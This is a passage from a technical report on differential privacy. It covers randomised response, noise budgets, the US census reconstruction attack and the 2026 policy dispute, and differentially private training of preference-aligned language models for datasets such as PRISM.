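| 4 | 55 | 93% | 98% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.98% | Above 99.99% |

These limits hold even for an observer who knows every other participant's answers, so a publisher doesn't have to guess which columns an attacker could match. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft that the US standards agency NIST finalised in 2025, lists this among the main advantages over removing identifiers.

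The guarantee does not cover conclusions that would hold without the person's data. Dwork (2011), one of the definition's inventors, gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study shows that smoking causes cancer. The finding would have harmed her whether or not she was in the study. Similarly, if published statistics show that most devout participants dislike a certain response, a manager can guess that a devout employee would dislike it too. Differential privacy allows researchers to publish this pattern, which t-closeness would hide, and limits only what the employee's own answers add.

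### Randomised response

The simplest way to meet the definition is randomised response, which is older than the definition. According to Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, the technique dates from 1965 and was meant for asking people sensitive questions in surveys.

Suppose researchers ask participants whether they prefer a response that defends legal abortion. Each participant tosses a coin in private. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they toss again and report "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. The report matches the truth three quarters of the time, because half the participants answer truthfully and half of the others give the true answer by chance.

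A participant who would truthfully say yes reports "yes" with probability 3/4, and one who would say no reports it with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. (The two datasets here differ in one person's answer, not in whether the person is present.) If the report is true with probability p, where p is above one half,

ε = ln(p / (1 − p))

Nobody can be sure what any participant thinks, but the researchers can still estimate the total. If a share s of participants truly prefer the response, the expected share of "yes" reports is

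r = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − s)

and solving for s gives the corrected estimate:

s = (r − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

If 450 of 1,500 participants truly prefer the response, the researchers should expect about 338 "yes" reports from them and 262 from the other 1,050. That makes 600 "yes" reports, or 40 per cent, which the formula converts to (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 30 per cent. The coin tosses give the estimate a standard error of about 2 percentage points. With 14 participants, the standard error would be 23 points, which makes the estimate almost useless.

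### Laplace noise on a count

A publisher who already holds the true answers can add noise once, to the total. The noise usually comes from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. For a count, the chance that the noise is further than t from zero is e^(−εt). Adding or removing one person changes the true count by one, which shifts the curve by one unit. The shift changes the curve's height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

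The amount of noise does not depend on the size of the group, so a count of 700 participants gets the same noise as a count of 14.

| ε | Noise 95% of the time | As a share of 700 | As a share of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Within 3 | 0.4% | 21% |
| 0.1 | Within 30 | 4% | 214% |

At ε = 0.1, the published count for the smaller group would be negative about one time in eight. Replacing negative counts with zero would raise the average published count from 14 to about 15. Near and Darais warn about this bias and about the loss of accuracy in small groups' counts generally. In their example, which counts the residents of one Massachusetts district by race, the margin of error for the smallest group at ε = 1 is larger than the group's actual count.

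Slider scores need more noise than counts. Suppose each participant scores a response once, from 1 to 100, and the publisher releases each group's average. One person's score can change the group's total by up to 99 points, so the total needs 99 times as much noise as a count. At ε = 1, the noise usually moves the average by less than half a point in a group of 700, but by as much as 21 points in a group of 14.

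### Adding up repeated releases

When several results draw on the same people's data, the publisher adds their ε values because the factors e^ε multiply. For example, e^0.5 × e^0.5 = e^1. Ten analyses at ε = 0.1 therefore have a total ε of 1. Practitioners call the largest total they will accept the privacy budget.

Publishing overlapping counts uses up the privacy budget quickly. If the PRISM team wanted to publish 20 of them with a total ε of 1, each could use only 0.05, and the noise on each would sometimes reach 60. Counts of groups that don't overlap, such as age bands, use less of the budget. Each person appears in only one band, so publishing all six uses no more than publishing one.

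K-anonymity has no such rule, as the example of the woman who visited two hospitals showed. If each hospital had published differentially private results at ε = 0.5, her total ε would have been at most 1, even if neither hospital knew about the other's release. Further calculations on the results can't weaken the guarantee, as long as they don't use the original data.

But the rule covers only differentially private releases. Near and Darais point out that protecting one release does not reduce the risk from an unprotected release of the same data. PRISM's files are already public, so publishing noisy statistics from them now would not make its participants safer.

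### What δ allows

Many systems use a looser version of the definition, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding δ lets the procedure exceed the ε limit by any amount in rare cases. A procedure that published each participant's full record with probability δ would satisfy this version. With 1,500 participants and δ = 1/1,500, it would expose one person on average. With δ = 0.00001, at the top of the usual range in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025), it would have about a 1.5 per cent chance of exposing anyone.

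Publishers accept the small risk of complete failure that δ allows in return for less noise when they release many results or train a model over many steps. Near and Darais prefer other variants that give similar savings without this risk. Publishers often convert these variants to ε and δ for comparison, but the conversion can mislead, and the resulting ε means little without its δ. In one of Near and Darais's examples, the same guarantee can appear as ε = 1.45 or ε = 4.39, depending on the δ chosen.

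### Who adds the noise

In local differential privacy, each participant adds noise to their answer before anyone else sees it, as in randomised response. In central differential privacy, participants give their true answers to a trusted curator, who adds noise to the result, such as Laplace noise to a count.

Local noise protects people even from the organisation that collects the data, but it reduces accuracy much more than noise added by a curator. At ε = ln 3, the noise a curator adds to a count has a standard deviation of 1.3 people, whatever the size of the group. With randomised response, the corrected count has a standard deviation of 23 people in a group of 700 and about 3 in a group of 14. This error grows with the square root of the group's size because every person's coin tosses contribute to it.

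The central approach suits most alignment datasets better because the research team needs the real conversations anyway. But the original files still exist, and the privacy guarantee does not protect them if they leak.

### Protecting one rating or a whole person

The definition compares datasets that differ in one person's data, but some systems protect a smaller unit, such as one row. Near and Darais consider the choice of unit more important in many ways than the value of ε. For example, protecting each taxi trip separately does not hide where a passenger lives if the passenger goes there every night.

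A typical Community Alignment participant makes 67 comparisons. If one always preferred the more religious response and used the coin method every time, each report would be fairly well protected, with ε at about 1.1. But an observer would see roughly 50 reports favouring the more religious response and 17 against it. Someone with the opposite preference would produce the reverse, so the chance of confusing the two is negligible.

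If a system protects each comparison at ε = 1, the guarantee for a person who made 67 comparisons weakens to ε = 67. The factor e^ε then has 30 digits, which is no protection. User-level privacy instead protects everything one person contributed as a single unit. The publisher first caps the number of comparisons per person, then adds enough noise to hide the largest permitted contribution. With a cap of 67, a count of comparisons at ε = 1 needs noise that often reaches 200.

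The noise would hardly matter across Community Alignment's 233,319 comparisons. But in a group of 14 people who made 67 comparisons each, it is 21 per cent of the total, the same share as when the publisher counted people instead of comparisons. Collecting more ratings from the same few participants does not reduce this share, because the noise needed to hide each participant's contribution grows just as fast. The cap on ratings per participant would also discard some ratings from the more active half of the participants.

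The unit of privacy is harder to define in conversations because people write about one another. If several participants describe the same colleague, removing one participant's data still leaves the others' accounts of that colleague.

### Which values of ε protect anyone

Near and Darais report a consensus that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases, but they call the choice of ε an open question. Many real systems use higher values. Domingo-Ferrer, Sánchez and Blanco-Justicia (2020), in *The Limits of Differential Privacy*, list reported values of 6 and 14 for two Apple operating systems and up to 9 for a Google tool. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* reports 17.14 for the file of persons in the 2020 US census.

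At ε = 14, an observer's odds can change by a factor of up to about 1.2 million. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues argue that no guarantee remains at that level, and they cite Frank McSherry, another of the definition's inventors, who reportedly called such values pointless for privacy. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) questions whether any value except 0 has a clear privacy meaning. That seems too strong, since every value sets an exact limit on how much the odds can change. The disagreement is about how much change people should have to accept.

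Cyffers defends ε, arguing that privacy risk is hard to estimate under any method and that dismissing ε as uninterpretable drives organisations towards methods with no guarantee. She also argues that a large ε can be safer than it looks when there are many possible answers. Suppose someone uses a version of randomised response to report their favourite of 3,790 emoji. At ε = ln 3, the report would be wrong 99.92 per cent of the time. For the report to be right 75 per cent of the time, as in the coin method, ε would have to be about 9.3.

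The example works only if the observer has no other clues. An observer who had already narrowed the favourite down to two emoji and then saw one of them reported could be almost certain it was the right one. People who attack alignment datasets often have such clues, as when a friend knows that someone took part.

A better argument for larger values is that ε describes the worst case, and real attackers may be much less successful. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) gives a theoretical success rate of more than 99 per cent for guessing whether someone is in the data when ε is above 7, but it also cites work by Lowy and colleagues in which values of 7 or more protected adequately against existing attacks. Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, also found a huge gap between the guaranteed limit and what attacks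 achieved.

Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) note in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that a failed attack may only mean that the test was too weak. Nobody can recall a published file when a better attack appears, so for open datasets the limit guaranteed by differential privacy deserves more weight than the results of today's attacks.

Specialists have not agreed on a value for epsilon. Those interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) mentioned values from 0.001 to 20, and five of them described values of 4 or below as common or ideal. One said that anything above 10 was "basically no privacy", while another accepted up to 20 for data with many attributes. Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set a value.

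Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, suggest that a publisher instead decide how confident an attacker may become and convert that limit into ε. In the New Zealand example, if an attacker's belief may rise from one in five to at most one in three, the odds may double, so ε would be ln 2, or about 0.7. This makes the decision easier to explain, though the publisher still has to guess what attackers believe at the start.

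Both sides agree that a single privacy budget value can leave out important information. Cyffers and Domingo-Ferrer et al. both criticise Apple for resetting the budget each day. According to Cyffers, Apple allowed a budget of 16 per person per day, which adds up to 480 over a month.

An epsilon of 1 or less gives real protection if it covers everything a person contributed to every release. Above about 10, the mathematical guarantee alone rules out very little, so any claim that the data is safe has to rest on tests of known attacks.

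### Why individual records are a poor fit

Differential privacy requires that one person's data have little effect on what the publisher releases. In a total over hundreds of people, one person has little effect, and a little noise can hide that effect. But a row in a published table exists only because of one person. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that releasing useful records of real individuals contradicts the core idea of differential privacy.

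Suppose a publisher simplified each PRISM profile to 15 yes-or-no attributes and applied randomised response to each, with a total ε of 1. If the privacy budget were split equally, each attribute would get 1/15 of it, and each reported value would be true 51.7 per cent of the time. A whole row would be correct about once in 20,000 attempts, compared with once in 32,768 for coin tosses. The publisher could still very roughly estimate how common each attribute was, but no row would usefully describe a participant. This example also leaves out the conversations, which can't be reduced to a few yes-or-no answers.

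Differential privacy suits a trained model better because a model, like a statistic, can combine small contributions from many people. Developers can limit each person's influence and add noise during training. Anyone can then copy or query the finished model without weakening the privacy guarantee. This matters because developers can't withdraw the model after release. A publisher can also generate artificial records from noisy statistics or from a model trained this way.

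Differentially private methods preserve patterns that many participants share. Cyffers accepts that they may not work when the purpose is to learn about particular people, as in personalisation. A reward model that predicts one participant's choices well has to depend heavily on that participant's ratings, and user-level privacy limits that dependence in anything released to others.

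## The US census dispute over privacy and accuracy

The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census after its own staff found that tables of totals can reveal the individual records behind them. The method protects privacy by adding random noise to statistics, which makes them less accurate, so the Bureau had to weigh privacy against accuracy on a national scale. Critics disputed how serious the privacy risk was and how much accuracy the noise sacrificed. In June 2026, the US government banned the method from new census statistics.

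### How totals reveal individual records

The smallest area in census tables is the block, which may have only one resident. Each published total gives an equation that the residents' records must satisfy, and with enough equations, only one set of records is possible.

In an invented block with three residents, a table of sex by age shows a man aged 30–34, a woman aged 30–34 and a woman aged 70–74. Other tables count the Hispanic residents. Let m, y and o stand for the man, the younger woman and the older woman, each equal to 1 if that person is Hispanic and 0 if not.

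| Published total | Equation | Possible answers left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | None | 8 |
| Two Hispanic residents | m + y + o = 2 | 3 |
| One Hispanic woman | y + o = 1 | 2 |
| One Hispanic resident aged 30–34 | m + y = 1 | 1 |

The three equations have only one solution, in which the man and the older woman are Hispanic and the younger woman is not. No single total reveals anyone's ethnicity, but together the totals let a person who knows who lives in the block attach an ethnicity to each name.

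*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs the records of a real block in Jefferson County, Alabama, from its census tables. Only one set of 16 records fits the tables, and it describes twelve Black and four white residents. One of the white residents is the block's only man aged 67–69, so anyone who knows his address and age can look up his recorded race.

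Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved a general version of this in 2003. Suppose a file holds one secret yes-or-no value for each person. An attacker can reconstruct almost the whole file from enough totals over different groups of these people, provided the errors in the totals are much smaller than the square root of the number of people, which is 100 for a file of 10,000. A publisher can prevent this only by releasing fewer totals or making them less accurate.

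### The attack on the 2010 tables

The Census Bureau published more than 150 billion totals about the 308.7 million people in the 2010 census. It protected their privacy mainly by household swapping. Before making the tables, it exchanged the locations of some households, particularly ones that stood out in their neighbourhoods. The swapped file still matched the original answers on block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity for 96.4 per cent of all people, but for only 74 per cent of those in blocks with fewer than ten residents.

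The Bureau considered the swapped file too revealing to publish. It released individual records for only a 10 per cent sample, and gave no location more precise than an area of 100,000 people. Abowd and colleagues, all Bureau employees or contractors at the time, tested whether someone could reconstruct the swapped file from the published tables.

Abowd and colleagues used 34 of the 180 sets of tables, which contained about 5 billion independent totals, or 16 for each person. Software searched for records that fitted all the totals in each area, and a second calculation measured how far any two solutions could differ. With ages in 38 groups, 70 per cent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, had only one solution. An attacker can run both calculations on public data, and so would know which blocks had been reconstructed exactly. When they left out two of the tables, the number of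 people in blocks with only one solution fell by 14 million.

The reconstructed records had no names, so the next step was a linkage attack like Sweeney's. Abowd and colleagues combined lists from four data companies, giving 286.7 million records with names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. They matched these to the reconstructed records by block, sex and age, then added the reconstructed race and ethnicity to the named records. This produced 166.1 million matches. According to the Bureau's confidential file, 68.5 million of them, or 41 per cent, had the right person and the right race and ethnicity.

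Only 37 per cent of the records in the lists agreed with the census on a person's block, sex and age. To simulate a better-informed attacker, Abowd and colleagues repeated the test with those details taken from the census. The attack then produced 267.8 million matches, of which 208.5 million were correct.

### What guessing would have achieved

In earlier versions of these results released by the Bureau, the best-informed attacker had about 180 million confirmed matches, or 58 per cent of the population. Abowd called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming", according to *Shots taken, shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021), a post on a statistics blog.

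The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper replied that the Bureau had not checked how many matches would occur by chance, an omission they compared to running a clinical trial without a control group. Their simulation suggested that chance explained most of the matches.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a block has 100 residents, spread evenly across 80 ages and two sexes. If someone invents 100 people at random, about 47 will have the same age and sex as a real resident. Abowd and colleagues object that Ruggles and Van Riper let several invented people match the same resident. Allowing each resident only one match lowers the number to about 37, which is still a lot for a method that uses only the block's size.

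Race is also easy to guess where most neighbours share it. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, guessed that everyone had the majority race and ethnicity of their block. He called this a "non-attack", because census tables are supposed to describe neighbourhoods.

The Bureau's later figures support the critics on this point. With the commercial lists, guessing the majority gave 76.3 million correct matches, nearly 8 million more than the reconstruction. With the better data, guessing was right for 76.6 per cent of matches and the reconstruction for 77.9 per cent. The national totals are therefore very weak evidence that the tables exposed anyone, but they are still in use. *Denoising the US Census* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) cites the attack as having exposed the data of between 50 and 180 million people.

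Krishnamurty Muralidhar raised a different objection in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (2022). He argued that an almost infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would attach different identities to the records. In later work with Josep Domingo-Ferrer, he argued that traditional methods can prevent reconstruction, and that a good reconstruction does not prove re-identification. Ruggles added that an investigator who realised that most of the reconstructed data were wrong would give up.

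The test for multiple solutions addresses much of this criticism. The tables fix the number of people of each sex and age group in every block, so solutions can differ only in race, ethnicity and exact age within a group. If exact age is ignored, at most 20.1 per cent of records nationwide could differ between two solutions. An investigator would not need to trust every record either, because the same test identifies the blocks with only one solution. But the warning against equating reconstruction with re-identification is sound, as the results for majority guessing show.

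### People who differ from their neighbours

Abowd and colleagues separated exposure from ordinary inference by asking what an attacker could have learned if the target had not answered the census. For example, a block might have nine white residents and one Asian resident. Without the Asian resident's answer, the tables would show nine white people, and an attacker would wrongly guess that the tenth was white too. An attacker who gets the Asian resident's race right must therefore have learned it from that resident's own answer.

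They applied this reasoning to people who did not share their block's majority race and ethnicity, were the only person of their sex and age group there, and lived in a block with only one solution. The commercial lists included 908,000 such people. The attack inferred a race and ethnicity for 587,000 of them and was right for 560,000, a precision of 95 per cent. Guessing the majority was right 3 per cent of the time, and guessing at random in proportion to the block's population was right 21 per cent of the time.

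This is strong evidence that the 2010 tables exposed individual answers. The number of these people is much smaller than the headline totals, about 0.2 per cent of those on the commercial lists. With the better data there were 3.4 million of them, and the attack correctly inferred the race and ethnicity of 2.3 million. Abowd and colleagues also found lower but still substantial precision in a wider group of 23.8 million people who differed from the majority in blocks of fewer than 100 residents. More than half of the attack's inferences about this group were right.

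The harm is harder to judge because the attacker must already know the person's name, address, sex and age, and a neighbour who knows all that probably knows the person's race. Abowd and colleagues reply that race was only an example, and that other tables could reveal whether someone is in a same-sex marriage, has adopted a child or has more people at home than the lease allows. This is plausible because those facts are harder to guess from the neighbours' characteristics. But Abowd and colleagues did not reconstruct households, so their experiment does not show how often such an attack would work.

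### How the 2020 system added noise

The Bureau's 2020 system uses the confidential answers to count people at six levels: nation, state, county, tract, block group and block. For the redistricting tables, it sorts people by type of housing, Hispanic origin, voting age and race, which gives 2,016 combinations. It makes 2,603 counts in each area, some of a single combination and others of larger groups, and adds separate random noise to each count. Ghazi and colleagues say this produces more than 10 billion noisy counts. The national and state populations stay exact because they determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives.

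Some of the noisy counts are negative, and the counts for a state's counties may not add up to the count for the state. A program called TopDown therefore looks for the non-negative whole numbers that are as close as possible to the noisy counts for the nation. It then does the same for the states, making their counts add up to the national ones, and continues down to the blocks. Finally, it writes one artificial record per person to match these numbers, and the Bureau makes its tables from those records.

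In the invented block of three residents, a small change is enough to mislead an attacker. If noise raised the last total from one Hispanic resident aged 30–34 to two, the equations would still have exactly one solution, but that solution would be wrong about both women.

All these counts share one privacy budget, which the Bureau divides among the six levels and the different kinds of count. Blocks do not overlap, so they need no separate shares. For the file of persons, the Bureau's test releases used a total ε of 4 and then 10.3, but users complained that the figures for small places and minority groups were too inaccurate. In June 2021 the Bureau raised ε to 17.14, mainly to make the data accurate enough for redistricting.

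At so high an ε, the formal guarantee alone ensures little privacy, although later analyses by Su and colleagues, cited by Ghazi and colleagues, found it stronger than the Bureau had originally reported. Tests of the actual attack give more useful evidence. Abowd and colleagues applied several methods to the 2010 answers, then attacked each result. The table covers the same 908,000 people on the commercial lists who differed from their neighbours.

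| Protection or guess | Inferences attempted | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping as used in 2010 | 587,000 | 560,000 | 95% |
| Swapping 5% of households | 723,000 | 710,000 | 98% |
| Swapping 50% of households | 485,000 | 371,000 | 76% |
| The 2020 system | 193,000 | 42,000 | 22% |
| Guessing in proportion to the block | 649,000 | 136,000 | 21% |

Under the 2020 system, the attack was about as precise as guessing. Even swapping half of all households did not make the attack that imprecise, and it made most statistics far less accurate than the 2020 system did. Swapping 5 per cent of households did worse against the attack than the real 2010 swapping because it did not concentrate on the smallest blocks. These results cover only one kind of attack, and a stronger one might do better against the 2020 system.

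The Bureau also considered suppressing risky figures. The rules it had used in 1980 would have removed up to 88 per cent of the block-level tables that states need to redraw electoral districts. Even then, an attacker could sometimes have worked out a missing figure by subtracting the published ones from a total.

### Effects on small places and redistricting

The 2020 system tends to overstate the population of small places and understate that of large ones because it removes negative counts while keeping totals fixed. Suppose an area of 1,000 people consists of a town of 980 and ten hamlets of two people each. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 and the publisher replaces negative counts with zero, the hamlets' average population rises from 2 to about 3. The town must then lose about 11 people to keep the total at 1,000.

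In 2021, Christopher Kenny and colleagues used the Bureau's trial data to test how the noise would affect redistricting. They found that the system tended to undercount racially or politically mixed areas. They also argued that the noise made it impossible to draw districts with equal populations, as US law requires. They showed that they could still predict voters' race accurately from names and addresses, and concluded that the noise gave little extra privacy.

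Abowd and colleagues reject the last argument because such predictions mostly use patterns in names and neighbourhoods that would exist without any particular voter's census answer. They also cite Christ, Radway and Bellovin, who found the new method about as useful for redistricting as swapping and better at protecting people's privacy. The complaint about accuracy was more serious, but it applied to trial data with more noise than the Bureau finally used.

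Kenny and several of the same colleagues revisited the question in 2024, using two runs of the system on the 2010 census, and found that the system's final figures were about as accurate as swapped ones. Both methods' errors were generally no larger than other census errors, but they could be substantial in places with few people. This weakens the case for going back to swapping, which protected people much less at a similar level of accuracy. The finding does not help researchers who study small groups. Ghazi and colleagues mention public health studies in which errors in the 2020 counts distorted death rates by race.

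Some of that error was avoidable. TopDown estimates a county from its own noisy counts and those of the larger areas that contain it, but it does not use the noisy counts for the tracts inside the county. Ghazi and colleagues at Google wrote BlueDown, a program that uses all of these counts. With the same noise, and therefore the same privacy, it reduced the error in county counts by race by 21 to 36 per cent. It also more than halved the error in some counts of people in prisons. They had to use the published 2020 data in place of the confidential answers, so the true gains may differ. The Bureau could apply BlueDown to the 2020 census now, because the program needs only the noisy counts.

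### The lawsuits

Alabama sued in March 2021 to stop the Bureau from using differential privacy, arguing that the method would give the state false figures for redistricting and deliver them late. Three federal judges refused to block it that June, considering the complaint about false figures premature because the Bureau had not yet published the data. Alabama dropped the case later that year.

In September 2025, two Republican groups in Florida challenged in court both differential privacy and imputation, which the Bureau uses to fill in people it could not reach. They said the methods had deprived Florida of seats in Congress. Differential privacy cannot have done this, because the Bureau adds no noise to state population totals. According to Loyola Law School's case page, *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*, the court dismissed the case in February 2026 because the plaintiffs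 had sued too late.

The plaintiffs filed a new complaint two weeks later without the claim about differential privacy, Beecher Local reports in *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026). The court dismissed the new complaint in July because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and they appealed to the Supreme Court. In its *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, the Department of Justice asks the justices to uphold the dismissal. The questions in the motion concern imputation, standing and the deadline, so the appeal is unlikely to settle whether the Bureau may lawfully add noise.

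### The 2026 ban on noise

The government ended the practice without a court ruling. On 4 June 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) declared that "any use of noise infusion is inconsistent with the Department's policies". The order covers everything the Census Bureau publishes from that date. The Bureau must prefer coarsening (grouping or rounding figures) and may suppress figures only as a last resort. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says the ban also covers household swapping and synthetic data. It attributes the ban to concern that noise had made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy.

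The 2020 figures for small places are partly invented, as supporters of the order can fairly point out, but swapping had the same effect in every earlier census since 1990. Before 1990, published figures were less detailed. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, describe the order as a move towards 1980 standards, which the Bureau has called insufficient.

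The strongest technical criticism is that coarsening does not prevent reconstruction. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, a post that other leading researchers co-signed, imagines two towns in one county, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling firm. Published totals always combine at least two firms. Suppose that North Bend's two firms employ 50 people, the county's two bottlers employ 40, and the two publicly owned firms, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler, employ 30. Adding 50 and 30 counts the North Bend brewery twice and each bottler once. Subtracting the bottlers' 40 leaves 40, which is twice the brewery's staff, so the brewery employs 20 people. The other firms' numbers follow.

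The Bureau can stop such calculations by publishing fewer totals or much coarser ones, but small places would lose the most information. North Carolina's budget office (OSBM, 2026) notes that the banned methods had allowed the Bureau to publish more about these places. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* reports that officials admitted the order would make some data impossible to publish. Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026) reports that the Bureau's leaders said at the same meeting that they were not discontinuing any data products. Both statements can be true if the products continue with less detail.

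Dwork also argues that the order's motive is political. She quotes a think tank founded by the president's budget director, which complained that differential privacy would make it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" even if the census asked about citizenship. Whatever method the Bureau uses, US law makes it a crime to publish census data that would let someone identify a particular person's answers.

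The Bureau had planned to use differential privacy again in 2030, but it now plans to release trial data made with a new method in mid-2027. The government has also proposed leaving noncitizens without green cards out of the count and dropping the questions on race and ethnicity (Law360, *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census*). Without those questions, nobody could repeat the 2010 attack in the same form, but states would lose the figures they use to check whether new districts treat minority voters fairly.

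### From census tables to alignment datasets

Reconstruction is a threat when a publisher withholds individual records but releases totals. PRISM and Community Alignment release the records themselves, so an attacker has nothing to reconstruct. The census result matters more to a research team that wants to replace open files with summary statistics, such as average scores by country or religion. If only one PRISM participant was born in a given country, the average for that country of birth would be that person's score.

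Updating published statistics can also reveal one person's score. Suppose eight Indigenous participants score a response, and a team publishes their average of 60. One of them then withdraws, and the team publishes a new average of 58 for the other seven. The scores added up to 480 before and 406 after, so the person who left had given a 74. Adding enough noise to hide this score would also make averages over so few people too inaccurate to be useful.

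The census covers everyone, whereas an alignment dataset covers a few thousand volunteers. Someone who is unique in a correct census table is unique in the population, and an attacker can assume that the target is in the data. Neither is true of PRISM. The law also requires US residents to answer the census, so the Bureau cannot let them choose whether to accept the risk. A research team can explain the risk to volunteers and let them decide, although they may misjudge it, as Netflix did.

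A comparison with guessing is useful for any dataset, and Neplenbroek and colleagues included one in their test on PRISM conversations. A study that reports how often an attacker infers a participant's religion should also report how often the attacker would be right using only everyone else's data. It should give separate results for people who differ from the majority in their group. In the census, the exposure fell on these people, and almost none of it showed in the national averages.

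## Training on human feedback under differential privacy

A research team can keep ratings and conversations private and release only a model trained on them. The model has no rows to link to other records, but its parameters depend on the training data, so people who can query it may still learn something about that data. Developers can limit what people learn by adding noise during training. How much accuracy the model loses depends on whether they protect only the rater's choice in a comparison, the whole comparison including its text, or everything one person contributed.

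### What an aligned model reveals

In a membership inference attack, an attacker who has a piece of text tries to find out whether a model's training data includes it. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa et al., 2024) presents such an attack for preference data. The attacker has a prompt, the response someone chose and the response they rejected. For each response, the attacker divides its probability under the aligned model by its probability under the same model before preference training. Training on a comparison tends to raise this ratio for the chosen response and lower it for the rejected one, so a large difference between the two ratios suggests that the comparison was in the training data.

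Feng and colleagues tested proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which the language model learns from a separate reward model's scores, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from the comparisons themselves. They measured how often a comparison from the training data scored higher than one from outside it, which would happen half the time by chance. For the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral, trained on ranked answers from the question site Stack Exchange, this happened 93 per cent of the time with DPO and 52 per cent with PPO.

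The reward model seems to limit how much preference data leaks through the language model, and PPO did not produce worse responses in this test. But Feng and colleagues attacked only the language model, so they did not measure the risk of also releasing the reward model, which is fitted directly to people's choices.

The risk also depends on the task. When the preferred response was the more positive film review, the attack on the DPO version of Mistral succeeded only 56 per cent of the time. This was probably because the model could learn the rule without memorising examples, whereas opinions on abortion or religion follow no such simple rule.

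Another attack aims to infer which response a participant chose. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, measured how much DPO improved a model's predictions of choices in its training data, then subtracted the improvement on choices outside that data. The remaining advantage was between 7 and 10 percentage points on three datasets. Someone who knew that a colleague had compared two particular responses could use the model to guess the colleague's opinion more accurately.

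### How private training works

Most private training uses an algorithm called DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). In ordinary training, the developer computes a gradient for each example, which is a list of numbers showing how to change every parameter to predict that example better. The developer averages the gradients over a batch of examples and changes the model slightly in that direction. DP-SGD adds three things:

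1. The developer clips each gradient. If its length is more than a limit C, the developer shrinks it to C.
2. The developer adds random noise, in proportion to C, to the sum of the clipped gradients.
3. A program called a privacy accountant keeps track of the ε spent, and training stops when the budget runs out.

For a batch of B examples with gradients gᵢ, the update is

update = (Σ gᵢ × min(1, C / |gᵢ|) + noise) / B

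Clipping limits how far one example can move the model, and the noise hides a movement of that size. The developer also picks the batches at random, which reduces how much each step adds to ε because an attacker doesn't know which batches contained a given example.

If each comparison is a separate example, a participant with 67 comparisons can move the model 67 times as far as someone with one. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, point out that this protects people unequally, and they study two remedies. The simpler one keeps the comparison as the unit and adds enough noise to cover the largest number of comparisons anyone made. The other samples people instead of comparisons, averages each person's gradients and clips that average. Under the second method, Community Alignment's most active participant,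 who had 249 conversations, would have no more influence than someone who had one.

The noise is a serious problem for small datasets because the developer has to add it to every parameter. In a model with a billion parameters, the combined length of the noise is about 32,000 times its typical size on one parameter. If that size is C and a batch includes all 1,500 PRISM participants, the noise after averaging is still about 21 times as long as the longest possible update. Most of the noise points in directions unrelated to the participants' preferences, but it still disturbs the model.

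### Protecting whole comparisons

Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023), in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to combine differential privacy with alignment through reinforcement learning. They trained privately at all three stages: imitation of good responses, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. They reported competitive results, but according to Jiang and colleagues, work of this kind has mostly used small models such as GPT-2.

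Jiang and colleagues used DP-SGD to train a 3-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's HH comparisons. At ε = 16, which is already weak protection, the model ranked the preferred response higher in 55 per cent of new comparisons, compared with about 64 per cent without protection and 50 per cent by guessing. Private training also took six times as long.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, report much smaller drops in score with a different optimiser. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 1.88 at ε = 3 and 1.87 without privacy protection. But it scored lower at ε = 1 (1.49) than at ε = 0 (1.60), where the data should have had no influence. They also describe their privacy accounting in two inconsistent ways. These results are therefore weak evidence that training at ε = 3 does not lower the score.

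### Protecting only the choice

If the prompt and both responses are public, only the participant's choice needs protection. The simplest method is randomised response, which reverses each recorded choice with a set probability before training. At ε = 1, the record keeps the true choice 73 per cent of the time.

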